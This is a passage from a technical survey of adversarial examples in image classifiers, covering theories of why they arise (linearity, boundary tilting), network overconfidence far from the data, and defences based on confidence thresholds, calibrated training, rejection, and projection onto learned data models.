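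### Large regions instead of pockets

The same experiments are evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the gradient-sign direction, they found a continuous stretch of wrong answers. They also averaged the predictions of twelve separately trained networks, which should have cancelled out errors specific to any one network, but the ensemble still had an error rate of 91.1%. They concluded that models built from linear parts "only behave reasonably on a very thin manifold encompassing the training data", partly because the models also gave confident answers to random noise. On this view, errors fill most of the ambient space rather than rare pockets of it.

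Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested the size of the regions by adding random noise to adversarial images. They needed considerably stronger noise to move an image completely out of the wrong class than the perturbation that had put it there, but the regions were less stable than those around the original images. Serban and colleagues report that Gu and Rigazio had also found the regions to be relatively large and locally continuous.

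Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured this in much more detail in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they looked for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was as close as possible, then tried random mixtures of those directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and the mixtures produced few surprises. For an ordinary network, the perturbations stayed hard to see until after the fiftieth direction. Adversarial examples are therefore poorly described as isolated pockets, although the original suggestion was right that random noise rarely finds them.

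### Objections to the linear argument

Tanay and Griffin agreed that linear classifiers can have adversarial examples but argued that linearity and high dimension are not enough to cause them. The attacker's effect $w^{\top}\delta$ grows in proportion to $D$, but so does the score $w^{\top}x$ if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, and the attack's success depends on the ratio of the two. To check this, they trained linear support vector machines to separate handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and again after enlarging the images to 200 × 200. The number of dimensions rose more than fiftyfold, yet both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test images took perturbations of $L_2$ length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases when spread evenly over the image.

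They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the pixels on the right equally. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to change each of the 5,000 pixels on the right by 0.5, which turns the right half grey, so the image really is halfway between the classes. The effects of the attacker's small changes add up across pixels, as Goodfellow and colleagues described, but the differences between the classes add up in the same way.

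Their third objection is that an explanation based on linear classifiers alone does not predict how differently the perturbations look for linear classifiers and deep networks. The perturbation for a linear classifier of 3s and 7s is plainly visible and resembles the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas the perturbation for a deep network on photographs is invisible in the image and looks like random noise when viewed on its own.

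Enlarging an image adds pixels that carry the same signal as their neighbours, so the first test doesn't cover inputs with many uninformative values. If a classifier gives weight to those values, each one helps the attacker without strengthening the class signal. Serban and colleagues take a similar middle position. They find Tanay and Griffin's evidence insufficient to refute the linear argument, and suggest that many small linear changes may carry an image across a tilted boundary.

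### A boundary that lies along the data

In Tanay and Griffin's explanation, the data lie only along a thin surface, the manifold, but the decision boundary extends beyond it. The boundary can separate the classes correctly where it crosses the surface and still lie very close to the data elsewhere.

The simplest case is the earlier score $u + cv$, with all data on the line $v = 0$ at $u = \pm 1$. Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for $u$ and $v$, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the data line and the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Then $c = \tan\theta$, and rescaling the score so that the normal has length 1 gives

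$$s(x) = x_1\cos\theta + x_2\sin\theta$$

At the two data points it equals $\cos\theta$ and $-\cos\theta$, so both are classified correctly for every $\theta$ below 90 degrees. Since the normal has length 1, the distance from either point to the boundary is also $\cos\theta$. The table splits the shortest step across the boundary into a part along the data line and a part away from it.

| Tilt $\theta$ | Distance to the boundary | Part along the data | Part off the data |
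|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.433 |
| 89° | 0.0175 | 0.0003 | 0.0174 |

At 89 degrees the classifier is as accurate as at 0 degrees, but the attacker's step is 57 times shorter and almost perpendicular to the data. Random noise would also cross such a boundary often in two dimensions, but it seldom does in 3,072, because a random step there typically has only about 1/55 of its length along the boundary's normal.

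Tilting any linear classifier's boundary by less than 90 degrees towards a direction in which the data do not vary multiplies every score by the same positive number, so no prediction changes. Real data usually vary a little in every direction, and Tanay and Griffin calculated the effect of tilting for normally distributed data. If the variance in the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance in the direction perpendicular to it, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the predictions for 0.2% of the data.

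They then examined whether training produces tilted boundaries by comparing support vector machines with the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average image. On the 3s and 7s, a strongly regularized support vector machine (one with a heavy penalty on large weights) deviated from the nearest centroid classifier by about 4 degrees. With very weak regularization, the angle was about 83 degrees, the classifier overfitted, and the perturbations became small and noisy, much like those for deep networks. Intermediate regularization gave the best test accuracy.

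However, the trained classifiers never tilted towards directions in which the data did not vary at all. A linear support vector machine builds its weights from differences between training images, so even when it overfits, it gives no weight to a direction in which the images don't differ. The example with all data exactly on a line therefore shows that a boundary can tilt without losing accuracy, but not that this kind of training would tilt it.

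Tanay and Griffin worked out the mathematics only for linear classifiers. They hypothesized that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of tilting, caused by overfitting, because the perturbations looked similar. Overfitting does not easily explain why perturbations transfer between networks trained on separate halves of the data. In the later dimpled manifold model, the boundary is curved and stays close to the data. In a competing theory, adversarial examples arise from non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class but that small changes can reverse.

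### Which predictions held

The three accounts make different predictions about the perturbations an attacker should find.

| Account | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Rare pockets | No general direction; each pocket has its own precise location | Can be arbitrarily small |
| Linearity | The sign of the gradient, largely shared between networks | Small per pixel when $D$ is large; the effect grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$ |
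| Boundary tilting | Off the data, where variance is low | Depends on the tilt, not on $D$ itself |

The linear account predicted the direction of adversarial perturbations better than the effect of their size. Gradient steps fool networks reliably, and attacks still use them. But according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the fast gradient sign method gave an error rate of around 63–69% on ImageNet for all $\varepsilon$ from 2 to 32 brightness steps. A sixteenfold increase in perturbation size made little difference, which suggests that the loss stops rising linearly at fairly small perturbations.

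Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether a linear approximation of a network is accurate over the length of an attack. A network of rectified linear units is exactly linear within each of many small regions, and they computed every region on the straight path from an image to its adversarial counterpart. The path crossed many regions, usually more than a random path did, and the gradient along it differed from the initial gradient by over 250% on average. The linear approximation is therefore inaccurate over that distance, although its direction is good enough to find errors.

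Goodfellow and colleagues also expected more nonlinear models to be more resistant. Sotoudeh and Thakur found the reverse, since networks trained for robustness had up to five times fewer linear regions along the same paths. Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training flattens the decision boundary and moves it further from the images. The tilting explanation is compatible with these findings, because a perfectly flat boundary can be close to the data or far from it.

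Evidence for tilting in deep networks is less direct. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports that training against stronger attacks brought adversarial examples closer to their projections onto the image manifold. It conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt towards low-variance directions, so attackers have to change the image in more meaningful ways. The observation fits the prediction about direction but doesn't establish that tilting is the cause.

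None of the three became the accepted explanation. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), a retitled version of *Adversarial Spheres*, listed excessive linearity and off-manifold inputs as separate hypotheses with no consensus between them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still called the origins of adversarial examples mysterious. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argued that linearity makes gradient attacks possible but does not determine which directions are sensitive. It proposed that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and an attacker can exploit the interference between them.

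## Confidence near and far from the data, 2015–2022

In *The Manifold Assumption and Defenses Against Adversarial Perturbations*, an earlier version of their paper on model confidence, Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018) started from the idea that a good network should be confident on the class manifolds and unsure far from them, where it has seen no training inputs. They therefore postulated that the regions where such a network is confident of different classes should be well separated.

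The postulate adds a requirement to the manifold assumption, as the earlier classifier with the score $u + 100v$ illustrates. That classifier makes no mistakes on the data, yet it is far more confident off the manifold than on it. If the score is the gap between two logits, the gap at the data point (1, 0) is 1 and the confidence is 0.73. At (1, 0.1), a short way off the manifold, the gap is 11 and the confidence is 0.99998. At (1, −0.1), the classifier assigns the wrong class with a confidence of 0.9999.

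A useless classifier can also satisfy the requirement. Wu and colleagues describe one that memorises its training set, answers with confidence 1 on those images and gives every class the same probability everywhere else. Its confident regions are as far apart as the training images, but it can't classify anything new. Satisfying the requirement is valuable only if the classifier is also accurate and confident on new natural inputs. It could then recognise many adversarial examples by its low confidence on them and decline to answer.

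### Confident answers to nonsense

Ordinary networks do not behave this way. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that people can't recognise but that a network classifies with high confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps a new image whenever the network gives it a higher probability for some class than it gave any earlier image. The search does not start from a natural image, so nothing keeps it near the data.

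They ran two versions. One started from random noise and changed individual pixels. The other evolved a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position. This produces regular patterns, such as stripes and repeated shapes.

| Network trained on | How the images evolved | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pixel by pixel | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST | As patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
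| ImageNet | Pixel by pixel | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | As patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The ImageNet network, a version of AlexNet, was much harder to fool with static, but the pixel-by-pixel search still found images that the network classified with at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes.

The patterns partly resembled the classes the network assigned them. The image classified as a starfish had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. The search only had to produce features that distinguish one class from the others, not the rest of the object. Some of the images also fooled a second network with at least 99.99% confidence, so not all of them depended on the peculiarities of one network.

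An obvious remedy is to add the fooling images to the training set as a class of their own. Nguyen and colleagues tried this. The retrained MNIST networks learned to recognise the old fooling images, but evolution produced new ones that fooled them, even after many rounds. The ambient space contains far more nonsense than any training set can cover. (Researchers later measured how many dimensions these confident regions have.)

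### Why confidence grows with distance

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a two-class linear classifier without constant terms produces logits that differ by 2 for some input, so its confidence is 0.88. Multiplying every value of the input by five raises the difference to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995. The larger input contains no more evidence for the class and is probably further from the training data.

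Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the same thing happens in deep networks built from rectified linear units. Within each of such a network's finitely many linear regions, the logits are given by $Vx + a$. Now take an input $x$ and move outwards along the ray $\alpha x$ by increasing $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them for good. From that point on, the probability of class $k$ is

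$$F_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} \exp\big(\alpha\,(v_l - v_k)^{\top}x + a_l - a_k\big)}$$

where $v_l$ is the row of $V$ for class $l$. Let $k$ be the class with the largest $v_k^{\top}x$. Every factor that multiplies $\alpha$ is then negative, so all the exponentials shrink towards zero and the confidence approaches 1. The theorem requires that no region's matrix $V$ have two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues consider a very mild condition, and it then holds for almost every direction.

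Rescaling the softmax can't prevent this. If one divides all logits by a constant, the confidence still approaches 1, only further from the data. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because these faraway inputs have high confidence.

The result depends on the kind of network. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms $e^{-\gamma\lVert x - x_l\rVert^2}$, one for each training example $x_l$. Far from all the examples, every term fades to zero, so all the logits become equal and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$. Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough. Let $A$ be the largest total difference between two classes' weights. All probabilities are within $\eta$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

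$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\eta)}$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$, $A = 100$ and $\eta = 0.01$, a distance of 2.64 is enough. Hein and colleagues said that finding neural networks with a similar guarantee was an important open problem.

The theorem doesn't directly cover images, because pixel values can't grow without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore tested networks for four image datasets by scaling up random noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 for MNIST to 28.1 for photographed house numbers. They then moved the scaled images back into the valid range of pixel values. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still had a confidence above 95%, so high confidence on noise also occurs within that range.

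### Teaching a network to be unsure

Hein and colleagues also tried to train the excess confidence away. In their simplest method, half of each training batch consists of blurred noise, and the network learns to give all classes equal probability on it. A stronger version borrows the inner maximum from adversarial training. It adds to the usual loss the term

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\max_{\lVert u - z\rVert_\infty \le 0.3}\; \max_{l}\, \log F_l(u)\right]$$

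where $z$ is a noise image. The algorithm looks near each noise image for the point with the highest confidence and lowers the confidence there. The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks on different inputs.

| Input | Ordinary training | With noise | With worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
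| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Adversarial examples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.1. Training on plain noise lowered confidence to that level on such noise, but a search near the same noise images still found points with a confidence of almost 1. Training against the worst-case points near the noise largely removed them without reducing accuracy.

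The effect weakens as the inputs become more like the training data. Confidence did not fall on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10. Confidence on adversarial examples fell on average, but when Hein and colleagues ranked natural images and adversarial examples by confidence, the ranking separated them hardly better than chance (0.512, against 0.5 for random ranking). The score for house numbers was better, at 0.778. Low confidence on noise is therefore achievable, but it is weak evidence of low confidence a few brightness steps from a photograph.

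A defence against adversarial examples needs low confidence only in this second place. Wu and colleagues took the same view of noise in their earlier version. They found high confidence on noise unsurprising, because nobody had trained the network to handle such inputs, and they wrote that the adversarial problem is not well defined near noise.

### Confidence close to the data

Wu and colleagues made their requirement precise in two ways. The strict version requires the regions where the network gives different classes a probability of at least $p$ to be at least $\delta$ apart throughout the ambient space. They knew of no way to train a network to satisfy it. The weaker version involves only the neighbourhoods of natural inputs. A classifier $F$ has $(p, q, \delta)$-separation if

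$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\,\exists\, y' \neq y,\; x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \delta:\; F_{y'}(x') \ge p\,\Big] \le q$$

Here $d$ is the measure of distance, for example $L_\infty$, and $\delta$ is a distance under that measure. The definition requires that at most a fraction $q$ of natural inputs have a point within $\delta$ that the classifier assigns to a wrong class with confidence $p$ or more. It allows any number of adversarial examples with confidence below $p$.

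Adversarial training encourages this property even though its objective does not explicitly include it. Let $\kappa(x,y)$ be the highest loss within distance $\delta$ of $x$, and let $\bar{L}$, the quantity that adversarial training minimizes, be the average of $\kappa$ over natural inputs. Suppose that some $x'$ within $\delta$ of $x$ has a probability of at least $p$ for a wrong class. The probabilities add up to 1, so the true class has a probability of at most $1 - p$ at $x'$. The loss there is therefore at least $-\log(1-p)$, which gives $\kappa(x,y) \ge -\log(1-p)$.

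Markov's inequality completes the proof. It limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be large: the share of cases in which it reaches $t$ is at most its average divided by $t$, since a larger share would by itself raise the average above its actual value. With $t = -\log(1-p)$, this gives

$$\Pr\big[\text{a wrong class reaches } p \text{ within } \delta\big] \le \frac{\bar{L}}{-\log(1-p)}$$

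For an average worst-case loss of 0.5, the limit is 0.72 at $p = 0.5$, 0.22 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.11 at $p = 0.99$. So a network that solves the training problem only moderately well can have adversarial examples near most natural inputs, but very confident ones near only a minority.

The limit at $p = 0.5$ can't be improved without further assumptions. For example, 72% of inputs could each have a nearby point where the true class and one rival both get a probability of one half, which is a loss of 0.69, while the loss is zero for the rest. The average loss is then 0.5, and an attacker can change the answer for 72% of inputs. Wu and colleagues suggested that such uncertain points are hard to eliminate because the manifolds have few dimensions, so a very large volume of the ambient space may lie around the edges of the confident regions.

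The argument has limits. On CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified only 45.8% of images under a strong attack. Each error contributes a loss of at least 0.69, so the average loss was at least 0.37 and may have been much higher. The argument also depends on the loss on new images, which can be far higher than the loss on the training images, even when adversarial training fits those almost perfectly. The proof does not use a manifold and would also hold for data that fill the whole ambient space, so finding well-separated confident regions in an adversarially trained network is no evidence for the manifold assumption.

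Such regions exist, at least to a useful extent. Wu and colleagues took 300 CIFAR-10 images and searched near each one for a point that the network misclassified with a confidence of 0.9 or more. They found such a point for 277 images with an ordinary network and for 26 with an adversarially trained one. Their margin of error is ten percentage points either way, so a larger sample would very probably give a rate above 82% for the ordinary network and below 19% for the adversarially trained one. The search can miss points, so the true share of images with such a point could be higher than 19% even for the adversarially trained network.

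### Rejecting the input or looking nearby

The simplest way to use this difference is a threshold. The classifier answers if its confidence is at least $p$ and otherwise rejects the input. Wu and colleagues tested the adversarially trained network with $p = 0.95$. When the attacker could change each value by up to 0.010, or about 2.5 brightness steps, rejection cut the errors from 11% to 1.1%. At a limit of 0.030, just under the usual 8 steps, it cut them only from 34.7% to 26.8%. Most successful attacks at the larger limit had reached a region where the network was confidently wrong. (The remaining 26.8% is well above the 26 in 300 found earlier with a looser threshold, so the two tests must have differed in some way, and their rates aren't comparable.)

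The method also rejected between 14% and 17.5% of unperturbed images. That might be acceptable in a medical system that can pass rejected cases to a doctor, but not in a car, which can't stop every time it rejects an image.

Wu and colleagues therefore tried to recover an answer for uncertain inputs. If an attack has pushed an image slightly out of its confident region, that region should still be close by. One version of their search finds the most confident point within a distance $\delta$ of the input and uses its predicted class:

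$$z^* = \underset{\lVert z - x\rVert \le \delta}{\arg\max}\; \max_i F_i(z)$$

Another method finds the nearest point with a confidence of at least $p$. The published paper combined confidence and closeness in a framework called Highly Confident Near Neighbor, in which a constant sets how much closeness counts. When the constant is zero, the method searches for the most confident point.

An exact search would succeed if the network has a confidence of at least $p$ in the true class of a natural image and no wrong class reaches $p$ anywhere within $2\delta$ of that image. The attacker moves the image by at most $\delta$, so a search of radius $\delta$ around the new position covers the original image and finds a confidence of at least $p$. The search also stays within $2\delta$ of the original, so the most confident point in it must have the right class. This guarantee requires separation over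 twice the distance the attacker can move the image, while adversarial training against perturbations of size $\delta$ only encourages separation up to $\delta$.

An exact search is not feasible for a large network, so Wu and colleagues used an attack algorithm as a defence. For each class, they used it to look for the nearby point with the highest probability for that class, and then kept the most confident result. This took so long that the earlier version of the paper tested only 150 images, all of which the network classified correctly before any attack. Perturbations of up to 8/255 fooled the network on 56 of them without the search and on 2 with it. The abstract reported an "almost perfect success rate" against attacks that had fooled the network without the search.

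The published paper was more cautious. In its larger test, the search corrected 94 of 352 labels that attacks had changed, about 27%. Its abstract calls the results encouraging and says the paper also discusses problems with existing adversarial training. Even the lower figure may overstate the method's success, because the attacks in both tests aimed to fool the network without the search. An adaptive attacker would look for a position from which the search leads to the wrong class.

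The search went wrong on three images in the earlier test, for which the network had given the correct class a probability of only about 50–60%. It changed the predicted class of a cat to frog, and of a car and an aeroplane to ship. Wu and colleagues found real frogs and ships that resembled these images, and suggested that the manifolds of these classes may not be well separated. If so, the premise that they are well separated is at fault as well as the network, and a better search wouldn't help. Projection defences from the same period also replaced an input with a nearby point, but they searched on a learned model of the data instead of relying on the classifier's confidence.

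### Making confidence fall with distance

Adversarial training aims for full confidence in the true class throughout the permitted neighbourhood. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) argued that this is the wrong target if the classifier can reject inputs, because nothing in such training makes the network less confident just beyond the neighbourhood. They trained the network to lose confidence within the neighbourhood, hoping it would stay unsure further out.

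During training, their attack looks within the limit $\varepsilon$ for the perturbation $\delta$ that gives any wrong class the highest probability. The network then learns to output

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\,e_y + \big(1 - \lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

where $e_y$ gives all probability to the true class and $1/K$ stands for equal probabilities. Stutz and colleagues set $\rho = 10$, which makes the fall very steep. With ten classes, the target for the true class is 1 at the image itself, 0.41 at a tenth of the limit and 0.101 at half of it. The other half of each batch consists of unperturbed images with their ordinary labels. This is close to the postulate of Wu and colleagues turned into a training objective, with distance from a training image standing in for distance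 from the manifold.

The new target also removes a conflict that arises when classes are too close together. If two points on a line are exactly $\varepsilon$ apart and have different labels, standard adversarial training requires confidence in both classes over the same stretch, and its best solution misclassifies the rarer point. Stutz and colleagues proved that their objective lets a classifier label both points correctly, because it can be unsure between them.

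In their evaluation, the threshold could reject at most 1% of the unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly, much less than the 14–17.5% above. They ran seven kinds of attack, most of which searched for confident errors, and counted an image as an error if any attack produced a wrong answer that passed the threshold. The table compares this method with adversarial training on half-perturbed batches, which could also reject images under the same limit. The figures are percentages of errors that pass the threshold, except in the noise row, which gives the percentage of altered noise images that the network accepts.

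| Input | House numbers: adversarial training | House numbers: calibrated | CIFAR-10: adversarial training | CIFAR-10: calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed images | 2.5 | 2.1 | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| $L_\infty \le 0.03$, as in training | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| $L_\infty \le 0.06$ | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| $L_2 \le 2$ | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 86.3 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |

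The method completely solved the problem of altered noise in these tests and reduced accuracy on ordinary images much less. Its results close to the images were mixed. On CIFAR-10, the network did slightly worse than the adversarially trained one against the kind of attack both had trained on, and neither resisted attacks of twice the size.

The figures for $L_2$ attacks, which look like the greatest success, must understate the true error. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.03, the most the second row allows, gives a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of 1.66, so every perturbation allowed in that row is also allowed in the $L_2$ row, where the limit is 2. The true error in the $L_2$ row should therefore be about as high as in the second row or higher, but the measured error is much lower. The $L_2$ attacks must have missed many adversarial examples that the $L_\infty$ attacks found.

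Stutz and colleagues recognised that their network was hard to attack thoroughly. On the house numbers, the best single attack run produced an error of 23.6%, compared with 39.1% for all 84 runs together. For the adversarially trained network, the best run came closer to the combined result, at 52.1% compared with 56.0%. They presented the difficulty of breaking their network as an advantage. It also means that a weaker evaluation would have considerably overstated the method's robustness, and even this one may have overstated it.

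Another approach keeps the usual training and improves the measure of certainty. *Adversarial Training with Rectified Rejection* (Pang, 2021) starts from the idea that confidence exaggerates certainty exactly when the answer is wrong. If the network gives a wrong class a probability of 0.95 and the true class 0.04, its confidence is 0.95. The more informative number is 0.04, the probability of the true class, which Pang calls the true confidence. Among inputs with a confidence above one half, the true confidence would perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. It is above one half when the answer is right, because it then equals the confidence, and below one half when the answer is wrong, because another class then has more than half the probability.

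Nobody knows the true class of a new input, so the network must learn to estimate this number by correcting its ordinary confidence. Pang (2022) proved in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* that the ordinary and corrected confidence together can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The method improved several forms of adversarial training in tests that included adaptive attacks, and it required little extra computation. But the estimate also comes from a trained network, so an attacker can try to fool both the estimator and the classifier.

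### Is rejection easier than classification?

All these methods rely on the intuition that noticing something wrong with an input is easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, with unlimited computing time, detectors can withstand perturbations at most twice as large as classifiers can.

A classifier with a reject option is robust on an image at distance $\varepsilon$ if it classifies the image correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies everything within $\varepsilon$ of it. Tramèr uses such a classifier to build one that has no reject option and is robust at $\varepsilon/2$. If the original classifier accepts an input, the new one returns the same label. If the original rejects it, the new one searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of the input for any point that the original accepts, and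 returns the original's label for that point.

If an attacker has moved an image by at most $\varepsilon/2$, the original image is within the search radius. The old classifier accepts the original, so the search always finds at least one accepted point. Any point it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from the original, and within that distance the old classifier never accepts a point with the wrong label. The same reasoning explains why a code that can detect a given number of transmission errors can correct half as many. The construction is very similar to the search for a confident neighbour, with "accepted" in place of "confident", and it requires the same doubling of the distance.

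The reverse is also true. Given a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$, one can reject every input for which its label changes anywhere within $\varepsilon/2$. If an input up to $\varepsilon$ from the original passes this test, the midpoint between them is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels this midpoint correctly because it is robust around the original, and it must give the input the same label because the input passed the test. This version does lower accuracy, since it also rejects natural images on which the classifier isn't robust.

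The search in the first construction is infeasible for real networks, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical defence. Human vision already shows that robust classification is possible, but Tramèr argues that the theorem is still informative because its construction uses an existing trained detector and no additional data. The evidence so far suggests that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computation does, since adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones. A very robust detector would therefore imply a surprising advance in classification, though Tramèr doesn't claim to have shown that extra computation could never produce such an advance.

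The theorem is most useful for checking whether a published result is plausible. Tramèr converted the claims for 14 detectors into claims about classifiers, and 12 implied robustness far beyond the best known. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at an $L_2$ distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best actual classifier had 30%. Another paper reported success on MNIST for perturbations larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. At that size, an attacker can substitute the other digit. Such claims arose mainly because most of the detectors had never been tested against an adaptive attack. Where robustness is mathematically proven, results for classifiers are close to those for detectors at twice the distance. The best proven accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 39% for a classifier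 at 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255.

Confidence-calibrated training passes the check easily. An error of 68.4% at 0.03 corresponds to a classifier with roughly 32% accuracy at 0.015, while the best classifiers in 2021 reached about 79% at almost the same limit. Passing is only weak evidence for a method, because the check doesn't reveal the problem with the $L_2$ figures either. The early result for the search for confident neighbours would have failed. Adversarially trained networks of that kind classify about 87% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the search kept 98% of those correctly classified images correct under attack, which would give a robust accuracy of about 85% at 8/255. The best classifiers three years later were still below 85% at half that distance.

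## Detecting inputs off the manifold and projecting them back, 2017–2020

Projection defences correct an altered image with a separate model of the data, rather than by searching for a confident neighbour. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) set out the reasoning in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*. If the separate-manifolds claim is true and the classifier is right at every point of every class manifold, any point it gets wrong must lie off the manifolds. An attacker who starts from a natural image therefore has to leave the manifold to cause an error, so moving the altered image to the nearest manifold point should undo the error.

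In the earlier example, the score is $u + 100v$ and all data have $v = 0$, but a tiny change in $v$ can reverse the answer. Projection would set $v$ back to 0 and restore the right answer, whatever coefficient training had given $v$.

The manifold point nearest to an adversarial example may differ from the original image. As in the search for a confident neighbour, it can be up to twice the attacker's limit $\varepsilon$ from the original, so it is certain to have the right class only if the class manifolds are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart.

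The argument depends on several premises:

- Natural images lie on the class manifolds, which are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart.
- The classifier is right on the whole of each manifold, including all the places where there is no test image.
- The defender has a model that covers the manifolds and nothing else.
- The search finds the nearest point on that model.

### Autoencoders

Meng (2017) trained the autoencoders in *MagNet* only on natural images, expecting them to reproduce such images well and anything else badly. MagNet processes an input $x$ in two steps.

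1. The detector computes the reconstruction error $\lVert x - r(x)\rVert$, where $r(x)$ is the autoencoder's output, and rejects the input if the error exceeds a threshold. For MNIST, Meng set the threshold so that each detector rejected at most 0.1% of natural validation images.
2. If the detector accepts the input, the reformer gives the classifier $r(x)$ instead of $x$.

For CIFAR-10, Meng added detectors that compare the classifier's output for $x$ with its output for $r(x)$. Reconstruction should barely change the class probabilities of a natural image, so a large difference is suspicious.

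A slightly altered image may escape MagNet's detector, but the reformer can often repair it. The reformer does worse on heavily altered images, which the detector catches more easily. Against the strongest attack Meng tried, which reduced the undefended classifiers' accuracy to 0%, MagNet rejected or correctly classified 99.5% of the altered MNIST images and 93.7% of those from CIFAR-10. It lowered accuracy on natural images from 99.4% to 99.1% for MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% for CIFAR-10.

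These attackers knew nothing about MagNet. When Meng aimed the attack at the reformer and classifier together, accuracy dropped to almost zero. Meng thought that no defence could prevent this, and proposed training eight different autoencoders and picking one at random for each use. When an attack targeted one autoencoder, accuracy with any of the others stayed above 90%. Overall accuracy was about 81%, since the attacker guesses the right autoencoder one time in eight. The protection fails if an attacker can fool all eight at once.

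The CIFAR-10 autoencoder is also unlikely to have represented a low-dimensional manifold. Its hidden layers had three values per pixel, as many as the image itself, so its design did not confine its outputs to a lower-dimensional surface. Training pushed it to change its input only because Meng added slight noise to the training images.

### Raising an image's likelihood

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, modelled the data with a probability density instead of a surface. They hypothesised that adversarial examples fool classifiers because they lie where the density of the training data is low. To estimate the density, they used a PixelCNN, a generative network that predicts each colour value of an image from the values before it:

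$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{D} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Their detector compares the input's probability with those of the $N$ training images. If $T$ of them are no more probable than the input, its p-value is $(T+1)/(N+1)$. With 50,000 training images, an input that is more probable than only 49 of them gets a p-value of 0.001.

Adversarial perturbations of up to 8 brightness steps clearly lowered the probability of CIFAR-10 images. Random noise of the same size also lowered it, but the classifier got 87% of the noisy images right, compared with 92% of the clean ones. Low probability is therefore a sign that someone has altered an image, but it doesn't explain why the classifier gets adversarial images wrong.

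To repair an image, PixelDefend looks for the most probable image within 16 brightness steps of it. An exact search is infeasible, and a standard gradient-based optimiser usually made the images *less* probable. Song and colleagues therefore used a greedy method that goes through the image one value at a time, choosing the most probable allowed value given those already chosen and never revising earlier choices. The repaired images were more probable than the adversarial ones but less probable than natural images.

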